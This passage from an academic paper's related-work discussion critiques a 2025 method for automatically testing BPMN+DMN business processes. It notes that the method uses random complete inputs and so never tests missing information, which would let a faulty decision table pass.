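More recent work still assumes complete inputs. Della Penna and Melatti (2025), in *Automating Execution and Verification of BPMN+DMN Business Processes*, translate business processes and their decision tables into Java programs and test them automatically. They evaluate the method by running a package-shipping process and a surgery process 1,000 times each. Every input gets a random value in every run, so the method never tests a missing one. Much like the adhesives program, the shipping example also uses a made-up number. If the table does not recognise the package type, it returns a length of −1, and the process stops with an error.

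Extending this method to missing information would take more than choosing random knowledge states instead of random values. Only about one in 33 million knowledge states for the greeting has a single greeting that is right in every remaining world, so in a thousand random states "Hello" would almost certainly be correct every time, and the faulty table would pass the test.
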